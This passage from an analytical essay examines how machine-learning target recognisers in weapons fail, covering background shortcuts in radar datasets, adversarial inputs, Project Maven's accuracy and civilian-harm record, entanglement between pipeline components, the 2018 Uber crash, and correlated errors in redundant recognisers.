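On MSTAR, hiding the vehicle left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, yet the network still identified the vehicle nearly three-quarters of the time. This shows that the ground contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but a network trained on whole images might not use it. The 2021 study and the analysis of MSTAR networks in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* are better evidence of whether such networks do. The ATRNet-STAR figure for familiar scenes may also overstate how well the background identifies a vehicle. The collection's official split divides images between training and testing at random, and Shaya notes that neighbouring views of the same vehicle are near-duplicates,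 so nearly the same patch of ground can appear in both sets.

The shortcut stopped working in new scenes. The networks were trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy on whole images fell from 97 percent in the training scenes to 23 percent in the new ones. A network trained on the vehicle alone did 8 points better, so the background was actively misleading the network trained on whole images. R&D World describes a similar problem in an earlier wildlife study, from 2018, which used automatic cameras at twenty locations. Animal detectors worked extremely well where they had been trained and poorly everywhere else.

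Yet the background accounts for only a small part of the drop. The network given only the vehicle also fell from 95 percent in the training scenes to 31 percent in the new ones. Its images still showed some ground, because the square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle was about 45. But vehicles also look different to a radar when conditions change, and *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* warns that this makes even the cues from the vehicle unstable.

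Shortcuts resemble proximity, one of Perrow's indicators of complex interactions. Engineers do not plan for a classifier to recognise tanks by the soil under them, but training can connect the soil to the label because it appears in the same images. Moving a weapon from a desert to a forest may therefore change its classifier's behaviour without any change to the software, and no diagram of the weapon would show why.

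### How far newer radar models have improved

Several researchers have tried to break the link between background and label by training networks on vehicles cut out of their surroundings or pasted onto other ground. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that networks trained on the vehicle alone did significantly better than networks trained on whole MSTAR images, and proposes a change to training that reduces the influence of the background. Shaya found an advantage for the vehicle-only network only when the scene changed; on the ordinary MSTAR test, it scored slightly lower.

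Another hope was foundation models, which are large networks that developers first train on broad collections of data and then adapt to particular tasks. Developers trained SARATR-X, a foundation model for radar, to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. One might expect it to pick out vehicles better than a network first trained on ordinary photographs, as Shaya's ConvNeXt was.

Shaya's comparison points the other way. SARATR-X and ConvNeXt did about equally well on whole images in familiar conditions. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X was 6 percentage points more accurate on MSTAR and 4 points more accurate on ATRNet-STAR, so it had learned more from the ground. Shaya suggests that learning to fill in missing parts of radar images may teach a network a great deal about terrain, but has not tested this. In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 17 percent, 6 points below ConvNeXt.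 That ranking is unreliable, because the benchmark's developers found SARATR-X slightly ahead when they trained the two networks differently.

Measured progress therefore depends on the test. Scores on the ordinary MSTAR test have been close to the maximum for years. On ATRNet-STAR, when the scene changes, the best published result for networks that use ordinary radar brightness images is 34 percent. That is too low to support a claim that foundation models have solved distribution shift in radar, though it is far better than guessing among 40 vehicles, and a weapon might need only to separate tanks from trucks, which is easier. Shaya tested only one foundation model, adapted in one way, and networks for infrared or aerial video may behave differently.

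### Small changes chosen to mislead

Adversarial inputs are inputs that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to make a network give a wrong answer. The changes can be too faint for a person to notice. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) takes its title from one such experiment, and in another a network labelled a turtle as a rifle.

One common explanation is that many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output, even if the recogniser computes only a weighted sum. An image of 100 by 100 pixels gives the recogniser 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. The recogniser multiplies each brightness by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, is 0.1, then changing a pixel by 0.01 changes the sum by an average of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If every pixel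 with a positive weight becomes brighter by 0.01 and every pixel with a negative weight becomes darker by 0.01, all the changes increase the sum, by a total of 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. A sum of −5 would then become +5, and the confidence score, using the earlier formula for the tank detector, would rise from 0.007 to 0.993.

Random noise of the same strength has a much smaller effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out. When every weight is 0.1 in size, the total change is typically about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, so the sum might go from −5 to −4.9, which nobody would notice. The number of inputs matters too. In the earlier network, which used only length and engine heat, changing both inputs by 0.01 could move the sum by at most 0.045.

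Real networks do more than compute one long sum, because their layers also bend and cut off values. The explanation assumes that they still behave almost like a sum when the input changes slightly. It accounts for why tiny changes can have large effects even when every weight works as trained.

Misleading a weapon is harder than misleading a program in a laboratory, because an opponent usually cannot edit the pixels inside a munition and has to alter what the sensor detects. The effect must survive changes in distance, angle and weather, and the opponent needs some knowledge of how the network responds. Even so, Amoroso and colleagues describe a physical test in which researchers altered the light falling on a stop sign and made a network classify it as a speed limit sign. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* cites attack studies in which small shifts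 in a target's radar signature affected recognisers. In a fictional scenario by Arnold and Toner, insurgents steal a targeting program and use it to design markings that make school buses look like enemy vehicles.

For accidents in Perrow's sense, adversarial inputs probably matter less than distribution shifts and shortcuts. Noise almost never lines up with thousands of weights by chance, so adversarial errors normally require an opponent. Ordinary battlefield measures, however, can cause a distribution shift without any intent to fool a network. For example, a crew may weld a metal cage onto a tank just to stop drones, but the tank then no longer looks like those in the training images.

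### Project Maven's record

More public information exists about Project Maven than about any other military use of recognition networks. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it has since grown into a targeting system that combines many kinds of intelligence. Its output goes mainly to analysts and commanders, but its detectors do the same job as those in a weapon. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, some of its algorithms now run inside weapons, including a loitering munition called Goalkeeper that could find and attack targets by itself.

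Early accounts of Project Maven's accuracy seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Both could be true if they measure accuracy differently. For example, a detector that finds 80 of the 100 vehicles in an area and also marks 100 rocks and bushes as vehicles has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 56 percent of its detections are false.

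The project later encountered many distribution shifts. *Point, click, destroy* describes models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Developers needed perhaps 10,000 labelled images to train one algorithm. Of more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22, they kept about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

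Long after that deployment began, Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometre, which would be 250 in a search area 5 kilometres on a side. Analysts can discard most of these. A munition searching alone would have to reject them using its own thresholds and engagement rules. The figure does not show how many of the false detections had high confidence scores.

In tests before 2025, human analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. But people are slower. *Point, click, destroy* recounts a drone strike that was about to begin when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. The Modern War Institute (2026) similarly says that algorithms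 can search more material than people can, but not necessarily more accurately.

### What the deaths in Somalia can show

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) examined whether Maven's arrival had changed the harm that American strikes did to civilians. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, published the study jointly with the news site The Intercept. Maven's software reached a base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before that date, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's version.

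Roughly two-thirds of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. At the old minimum rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The minimum rate also rose, to 0.52. Faster targeting could have contributed to the number of strikes even if every detection was right, because one of Maven's purposes was to find more targets.

Other things changed shortly before Maven arrived. President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, and the military relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. More junior commanders could also approve strikes. The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used Maven, and according to the study itself, establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". A causal link is even harder to establish because, Kraus reports, the first special operators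 in Somalia to receive the software found it useless and disconnected it, although operators there later found some uses for it.

The counts are even weaker evidence of recognition errors, because they don't record what the software labelled or what was really there. Manson reports that the first Maven models correctly detected less than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent, but nothing links those figures to Somalia. Maven's developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from that country, so terrain should have been less of a problem there. Even so, the early algorithms were erratic in Somalia and, according to *Point, click, destroy*, labelled clouds as flying school buses.

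The case Shabibi describes in most detail, from Syria, may not involve a recognition error. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle and brought the men to the commander's attention, and the fatal mistake was judging them to be a threat.

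The study undercuts the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, since Shabibi found no evidence of this in Somalia. To learn about recognition errors, an investigator would need the detections and confidence scores behind each strike, and a reliable account of what was on the ground.

### Rules and people are brittle too

None of these weaknesses is entirely new. A template matcher may also miss a tank without its turret if its library has no image of one, and template libraries lack some viewing angles too. Methods were exploiting MSTAR's clutter in 2004 and 2005, years before deep networks dominated the field. Any recogniser that sums thousands of weighted pixels is vulnerable to adversarial inputs, because many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in the result.

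People also make lethal mistakes. During the American withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten civilians. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team blamed their deaths on the delay in applying AI to drone video. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The Maven tests contradict this as a general claim, because the analysts were right more often than the network. It may still hold for particular tasks, such as noticing a shepherd quickly. A fair test would give the same unfamiliar images to a network, a rule-based recogniser and trained analysts, but the Maven figures cover only the network and the analysts.

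An engineer can trace a rule-based recogniser's failure on a turretless tank to one template or limit, but a neural network's failure in snow results from what thousands of training images did or did not contain. It is therefore hard to list in advance the conditions that will trigger the network's errors.

Machine-learning systems also make different kinds of errors from people. People tend to confuse things that resemble each other, such as a truck and a missile launcher, and militaries can plan for that. In Afghanistan, Maven's software labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. Amoroso and colleagues argue for keeping people in control because a human operator would never mistake a slightly altered school bus for an ostrich. Their argument is strong when someone looks at the image, because an absurd label is easy to dismiss. It is weaker when the operator sees only a plausible label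 and a high score, and an operator cannot catch the error at all if the munition attacks without human approval.

Rules and people can also be confident and wrong. A rule returns "tank" without any sign of doubt whenever every measurement is within its limits. But an analyst seeing snow for the first time knows that it is snow, and can slow down or ask a colleague. A network's score provides no such warning, so detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a separate check. The network will also make the same mistake each time it receives the same image, as will every copy in other weapons.

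## Entanglement between learned components in the targeting chain

A network's wrong label does harm only through the components that use it, which in a weapon include the tracker, the engagement rules and the guidance. Engineers adjust each component to suit the others' outputs. This creates entanglement, meaning that changing one input, model or threshold changes the behaviour of the rest.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by Google engineers who had to maintain machine-learning software, describes entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one input shift, a model may come to rely differently on all the others. Adding or removing an input or altering a training setting can have the same effect. Programmers normally contain such effects by dividing software into modules with strict boundaries,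 so that they can rewrite one module without disturbing the next. Sculley and colleagues argue that these boundaries are hard to enforce around a trained model, because engineers use machine learning when they cannot write down the behaviour they want.

The paper draws on experience rather than experiments, and its slogan is exaggerated. A new detector changes the numbers that a Kalman filter receives but not the filter's equations, and the change matters only if someone built an assumption about those numbers into the filter.

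### A better detector that produces more false tracks

Suppose a munition's tracker confirms a target when the detector marks the same place in three consecutive frames with a score above 0.6. With the old detector, clutter such as a hot rock scores above 0.6 in 10 percent of frames, and a real vehicle does in 80 percent. The developers install a new detector that ranks objects better but gives everything higher scores. Clutter now passes the threshold in 20 percent of frames and vehicles in 95 percent.

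If the frames are independent, the chance that a given rock becomes a false track rises from 0.10³ = 0.001 to 0.20³ = 0.008. Among 10,000 such rocks, the tracker would confirm 80 instead of 10, even though its code has not changed.

With the threshold at 0.7, the new detector might pass clutter in 8 percent of frames and vehicles in 85 percent, which is better than the old detector on both counts. The problem is applying the old threshold to the new scores. Sculley and colleagues warn that a threshold set by hand may no longer be valid after a model update, and suggest having software choose it from data held back from training.

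Hand-written chains have the same weakness, but an engineer who loosens a brightness rule knows that more clutter will reach the tracker. Retraining a network can shift all its scores without anyone intending it. The same shift can also happen without an update. If flying over snow instead of sand doubles the rate at which clutter passes, false tracks again increase eightfold.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, however, because the camera takes thirty frames a second and a hot rock looks almost the same in each. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a way to argue that an automated car's perception is safe, notes that errors caused by rain may be independent from one frame to the next, while those caused by the reflectance of a car's surface recur in every frame.

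Suppose consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a rock that has passed once has a 90 percent chance of passing again in the next frame. The chance of a false track is then 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 with the old detector and 0.20 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162 with the new one, so the update only doubles the number of false tracks. But waiting for three frames gives little protection. Even before the update, the tracker would confirm 810 rocks in 10,000, when an engineer who assumed independence would have expected 10.

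### Correction cascades and undeclared consumers

Entanglement can also build up through shortcuts that seem sensible at the time. A correction cascade begins when engineers adapt an existing model to a slightly different problem by training a small second model to adjust its output. Suppose a classifier gives tanks in snow a score of 0.75 instead of the usual 0.95. The developers add a correction network that raises the score for "tank" by 0.2 whenever the image shows snow. A year later they install a new classifier that handles snow properly. The correction still adds 0.2, so a truck in snow that scores 0.72 for "tank" gets 0.92 and passes the engagement rule's threshold of 0.9.

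Removing the correction would solve this. But if the developers have since trained a second correction, for a new camera, on the output of the first, they must redo that too. Sculley and colleagues describe how such a chain can reach a deadlock, in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse. They recommend teaching the original model to handle the new case, or accepting the extra work of a separate model.

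An undeclared consumer is software that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. For example, a guidance engineer writes software that roughly estimates the distance to a vehicle from the width of the box that a detector draws around it, since a vehicle looks half as wide at twice the distance. The detector's developers later release a version whose boxes fit more tightly and are 10 percent narrower. Their tests show an improvement, but the guidance software now calculates a distance of 556 metres to a truck that is 500 metres away.

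Sculley and colleagues call this a "hidden tight coupling". Perrow uses "tight coupling" to mean a lack of slack and time, so the hidden link between box and range is closer to what he calls interactive complexity. It resembles the route that oil took into the engine room of the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a route that appeared on no drawing of the ship.

Weapon developers can control such links more strictly than a web company can. They can restrict access to a model's output, document every interface and keep the old version in service until they have tested the new one with everything that depends on it. An interface document may not be enough, though, if it fixes only format and units, because a description such as "box width in pixels" remains accurate even if the new model draws smaller boxes.

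Freezing versions also protects against changes by suppliers. The developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) build AI agents that write software, usually on top of another company's model. They reported that a supplier's update could change their system's performance, or make its surrounding mechanisms useless, even if they had changed nothing.

### When improving one model makes the whole worse

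In the tracker example, choosing a new threshold repairs the damage. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, examined a problem that is harder to repair. They define a self-defeating improvement as a change that improves one model on its own test but worsens a second model that uses its output, even after engineers have retrained the second model to suit the first.

To explain how this can happen, they split the second model's error into three parts. Suppose a depth model estimates the distance to everything in an image, and a vehicle detector uses those estimates. The table gives invented error rates in percent.

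| Detector | With old depth model | With new depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, with ideal inputs | 5 | 5 |
| Best possible with these depth estimates | 12 | 10 |
| Best of the type the engineers chose | 15 | 17 |
| The one that training produced | 18 | 21 |

The gap between the top two rows is the upstream error, which comes from the depth estimates themselves. It shrinks from 7 points to 5, so the new estimates contain more of what a detector needs. The next gap, the downstream approximation error, grows from 3 points to 7 because the chosen type of detector is too simple to exploit the new estimates. The last gap is the downstream estimation error, which arises because training uses limited data and rarely finds the best detector of its type. It grows from 3 points to 4. Together, the three changes make the detector 3 points worse.

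A compatibility error can also appear with two upstream models. If an infrared classifier mistakes ten trucks for tanks and a radar classifier mistakes six decoys for tanks, a weapon that requires both to agree makes no false identifications, because the classifiers never misidentify the same object. The developers then replace the infrared classifier with one that identifies all the trucks correctly but mistakes the same six decoys for tanks. The new classifier makes four fewer mistakes than the old one, but the weapon now makes six false identifications. If the two classifiers agree on every object, retraining the component that combines them cannot help, because the second classifier's output adds no information.

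Wu and colleagues then looked for the effect in the kind of software a self-driving car might use. A depth model compared images from two side-by-side cameras to estimate disparity, the distance each point shifts between the two images, which is larger for nearer objects. Two separate detectors then used the result to find cars and pedestrians. The team trained one depth model to minimise errors in depth and another to minimise errors in disparity. As expected, the second did better on the disparity test, with an average error of 1.21 instead of 1.28.

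The car detector did worse after it was retrained on the new estimates. Its average precision, which measures how well it finds objects without raising false alarms, fell from 39.91 to 38.75, and that of a second type of car detector fell from 33.64 to 32.78. The new depth model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to upstream error, since the disparity test gave credit for accuracy at close range, which was of little use for detecting the cars.

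Pedestrian detection got worse for a different reason. One detector's score dropped from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new depth estimates were better. The team had also trained the detector on distant pedestrians, who looked noisier with the new depth model, and this apparently made it worse at learning the shape of a person. When they retrained it on nearby pedestrians only, switching to the new depth model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

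The car result is a loss of about one point in one system, and the new depth model was arguably never an improvement for finding cars. However, the developers of a component often have only their own test to judge it by. Wu and colleagues also accept that improving one model often improves those that depend on it. Their pedestrian result is more worrying for weapons, because the depth estimates had improved where the test measured performance, and finding the cause took a further experiment.

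### How common the effect is

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham and Ho, 2026) reports larger and more recent tests. Pham and Ho switched a detector from low to high image resolution and recorded whether the driving software that used it made better or worse decisions. In one frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution. The software got the bus's position wrong and braked hard, although the bus was not in the car's way. Across several driving datasets and driving programs, 34 to 62 percent of the switches that affected decision quality made the decision worse.

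Most switches had no effect. In the largest braking test, the switch had an effect in 2,893 of 34,149 frames. Using high resolution throughout removed about half of the total penalty for bad braking on one collection, but brought no reliable improvement in the largest test.

The harm persisted after the obvious repairs of giving each resolution its own confidence threshold and requiring an object to appear in three frames. The second repair changed the harmful share by at most 6.8 percentage points. The braking program was a hand-written rule, so a learned component can be entangled with software that is not learned. The same change can also help one program that uses the output and harm another, as the switch did in 40 of the 79 frames where it affected both driving programs. Pham and Ho scored each decision separately, so they could not establish whether the effects add up over a whole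 drive.

A new component can disable a check further along the chain. The robot in *TRACE* (2026) follows a person by camera and compares candidates to check that it is following the right one. With a different detector, the robot more often found only one person in view. Because the check needs two candidates, it was unavailable in 44.6 percent of steps, up from 32.2 percent, although neither component had malfunctioned.

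Testing changes one at a time may not reveal such problems. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a system for spotting faked medical images adopted seven changes at once, each safe by itself. Together they made its accuracy uneven, so that it recognised 94 percent of real images but only 72 percent of fakes, and ten further rounds of adjustment did not correct this. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, concludes that repairing one component changes the next one's input, so engineers must retest that component too.

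Training the components together to avoid mismatches creates other dependencies. *UBD-Bench* (2026) examined networks that combine a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Joint training degraded the part that processes the camera images, including its early layers. If an enemy jams the radar on a weapon whose infrared and radar processing were trained together, the infrared fallback might therefore be weaker than the designers expect.

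Other research is more encouraging. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that systems that pass work between several language models often improve when one module does. In a simple case, one module had to find a question in a table and the next had to answer it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was perfect at finding the question and Gemini 1.5 Pro at answering it, and a system that gave each model the job it did best made no mistakes. Chen and colleagues concede that their assumptions do not always hold. Developers can also design systems to behave this way. *Optimas* (2025) learns a score for each component from the performance of the whole system, so that raising one component's score should also benefit the rest.

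The closest comparison to a targeting chain is *ModTrack* (2026), a tracker that combines data from several cameras. When its developers fed it perfect detections, its accuracy on one test matched that of trackers trained as a single unit. They conclude that better detection improves tracking without any change to the tracker. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, perfect depth estimates also helped, raising the car detector's score to 68.06. The harm came from a partial improvement, which reduced some errors and increased others, and real updates to a weapon's detector will nearly always be partial too.

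*Li-ViP3D++* (2026) reports that supporters of separate modules value them because engineers can upgrade one at a time and trace errors more easily. It also reports that nobody has yet found a practical way to stop errors accumulating from stage to stage in real time. Entanglement is therefore a matter of degree, and developers can measure it by replacing one component and testing the whole chain.

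### Feedback between detector and sensor

In the chain described so far, information passes in one direction, from the sensor towards the guidance. In a weapon that searches for its own target, information also passes back to the sensor. The detector's output turns and zooms the camera, which determines what the detector receives next. This loop repeats many times a second. A weapon's detections may also influence its later training data, but that loop takes weeks or months.

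Suppose the detector gives a hot rock a score of 0.65, and the camera zooms in on it. A truck that was at the edge of the picture is now outside it, so the detector cannot correct the mistake by switching to the truck. The rock fills more of the frame and may look unlike anything in the training images. The successive frames are also far from independent, because the first error determined what all the later frames show.

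Missed detections can be just as persistent. Suppose a target moves across the camera's view at 2 degrees a second, and the view extends 5 degrees to either side of the centre. If the camera stops following, the target moves from the centre out of view in 2.5 seconds. A detector that misses every other frame will keep the target in view. A detector that alternates between three seconds of misses and three seconds of detections has the same average detection rate, but it loses the target and cannot find it again unless the weapon starts a new search. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a similar result from simulations of automated driving, in which the length of unbroken spells without a detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did.

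*Leveraging Event Streams with Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Tracking* (2024) tested this kind of loop with a drone that used a learned policy to follow a target. The policy worked well with exact detections, tracked slightly less well when the researchers added noise at a level of 0.06, and lost the target at 0.12. However, they had trained it only on exact detections, so the noise was also a distribution shift, and training with noise might have made the policy more robust. They propose mapping raw sensor data directly to the drone's movements instead.

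Weapons had feedback loops, one of Perrow's indicators of complex interactions, before they used machine learning. A traditional heat-seeking missile, for example, turns its sensor towards whatever it has detected. A learned detector adds errors that are harder to foresee, and the loop can prolong them.

### The 2018 Uber crash

Public investigators have documented one fatal case in which several such interactions combined. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The account below follows *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the National Transportation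 Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

The software combined data from lidar, radar and cameras to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The label determined how the software predicted the object's path. For example, the software assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It refined each prediction with the object's earlier positions. The software assumed no goal for an object labelled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started the prediction again.

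| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg; the car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
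| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; braking is suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | The operator turns the wheel |

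The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person moves about 4 metres in three seconds, enough to show that she is crossing the road. But the software kept erasing the evidence of her movement. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators regularly encountered them.

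Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator that the wait had begun. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software would not brake hard just to lessen the impact.

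The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the car's brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

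That left the operator as the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and so would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the videos of them at work.

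The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) reanalyses the crash using accident theories, including Perrow's, and emphasises that its sources were organisational and cultural as well as technical. He also cites a police calculation that Herzberg would have been safe had she walked another 2.1 feet.

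After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to allow for people crossing the road anywhere, and to brake without the delay. It also arranged for Volvo's system to stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

Most of the interactions involved rules written by programmers, who had reasons for deciding to discard old positions, suppress braking and switch off the Volvo system. Discarding old positions was harmless when an object's label stayed the same, but became dangerous when the car's perception software kept changing the label. A developer who tested only the labelling, or only the path prediction with correct labels, could easily have missed the problem.

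### What carries over to weapons

The same interaction could occur in any weapon whose software uses a label to predict movement. Suppose a munition is three seconds from its target and its software checks whether any civilian vehicle will come within 20 metres of the target. A bus is 40 metres from the target and approaching at 8 metres a second, so it will be 16 metres away when the munition arrives. If the bus's label has just changed and the software has discarded the bus's track, the software predicts that the bus will still be 40 metres away, and the check passes.

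A delay meant to filter out false alarms could also make a weapon miss its last chance to abort. If the designers require a warning to persist for one second before the munition breaks off, a munition diving at 50 metres a second will travel 50 metres before it responds. Weapons are also likely to have problems like Uber's with the Volvo system, since they often combine sensors and safety devices from different manufacturers, and switching one off may be the easiest way to stop it interfering with another.

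A moving car that fails to react may hit someone, whereas a munition that is still searching can usually hold its fire when labels keep changing. The same instability would therefore more often make the munition miss an opportunity than kill the wrong person. This protection disappears once the munition has begun its dive. Defensive weapons, such as a ship's guns against incoming missiles, also lack it, because a delay in firing can be fatal to the crew.

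Evidence will also be harder to obtain. The NTSB could trace the changing labels to a tenth of a second because the car's records survived and Uber handed them over. A munition usually destroys its computer when it hits, so investigators would have only the data it transmitted beforehand, which armed forces may keep secret. The lack of a comparable public case involving a weapon is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

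## Shared models and errors that occur together

Components can also fail together without passing errors to one another. Engineers often guard against a faulty part by adding another that does the same job, such as a spare pump or a second recogniser. This redundancy gives its full benefit only if the failures are independent, meaning that when one part fails, the other is no more likely to fail than usual.

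### What a second recogniser adds

Suppose a munition has two recognisers that each miss 1 percent of targets, and it counts a target as found if either one detects it. Out of a million targets, each recogniser misses 10,000. If the misses are independent, the second recogniser also misses 1 percent of the 10,000 that the first misses, so the munition misses 100 targets, or 0.01 percent.

Suppose that a tenth of each recogniser's misses have a shared cause, such as a lack of snow in both sets of training images. Both miss the same 1,000 targets for that reason. Each also misses 9,000 others, and by chance about 81 of those are the same for both. In total, both recognisers miss about 1,080 of the same targets, or 0.11 percent of all targets, eleven times the figure for independent misses. The second recogniser is still useful, because it finds nearly nine-tenths of the targets that the first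 one misses.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give a general formula for how often two recognisers miss the same target. If each misses a share p of targets, both miss about ρp + p², where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the recognisers always fail on the same inputs. For a given positive correlation, assuming independence underestimates joint misses by a larger factor as the recognisers improve. If each misses 0.1 percent of targets, a correlation of 0.1 makes joint misses about a hundred times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

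The same arithmetic applies to false identifications if the weapon attacks only when both recognisers report a tank. But the weapon then loses a target whenever either recogniser misses it, which happens 1.99 percent of the time if the misses are independent.

Developers cannot easily check whether errors are independent. If a recogniser misses none of 300 test targets, they can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below 1 percent. To show directly that two recognisers both miss the same target less than 0.01 percent of the time, they need about 30,000 targets without a joint miss. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the pair directly. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, similarly argues that experiments cannot justify assuming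 independence in conventional software that must be extremely reliable.

### One network in a hundred weapons

A backup computer running a copy of the same network protects a weapon against a broken chip, but the copy would repeat any labeling error the network makes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that hardware redundancy works well because parts wear out independently, and that this benefit does not automatically extend to software design mistakes.

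Copying one network across a fleet can make many munitions err together. Suppose a hundred munitions carry the same network, which errs in 1 percent of encounters. If their errors are independent, a hundred encounters produce one error on average, with a 37 percent chance of no errors and only about a 0.3 percent chance of five or more. If all hundred munitions receive the same input, the average is still one error, but there is a 99 percent chance that none errs and a 1 percent chance that they all do.

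Munitions in service rarely receive identical images, because each approaches from its own angle, but they can share conditions such as weather. Suppose the network makes errors in 20 percent of encounters in snow and in none otherwise, and it snows on one day in twenty. The average error rate is again 1 percent, but on a snowy day about 20 of the hundred munitions will err, possibly after weeks without an error.

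In 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. An article in Small Wars Journal describes that failure as confined to one battery's identification system, and contrasts it with a faulty AI model, which would fail in every unit that ran it. This overstates the difference, since armed forces also copy conventional software across batteries.

Learned components can have a common-mode connection through a shared training set, even though the training set is not installed in the weapon. Two recognisers trained on the same data can therefore have a common-mode failure even if their sensors, computers and power supplies are separate.

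### Programs that people wrote separately

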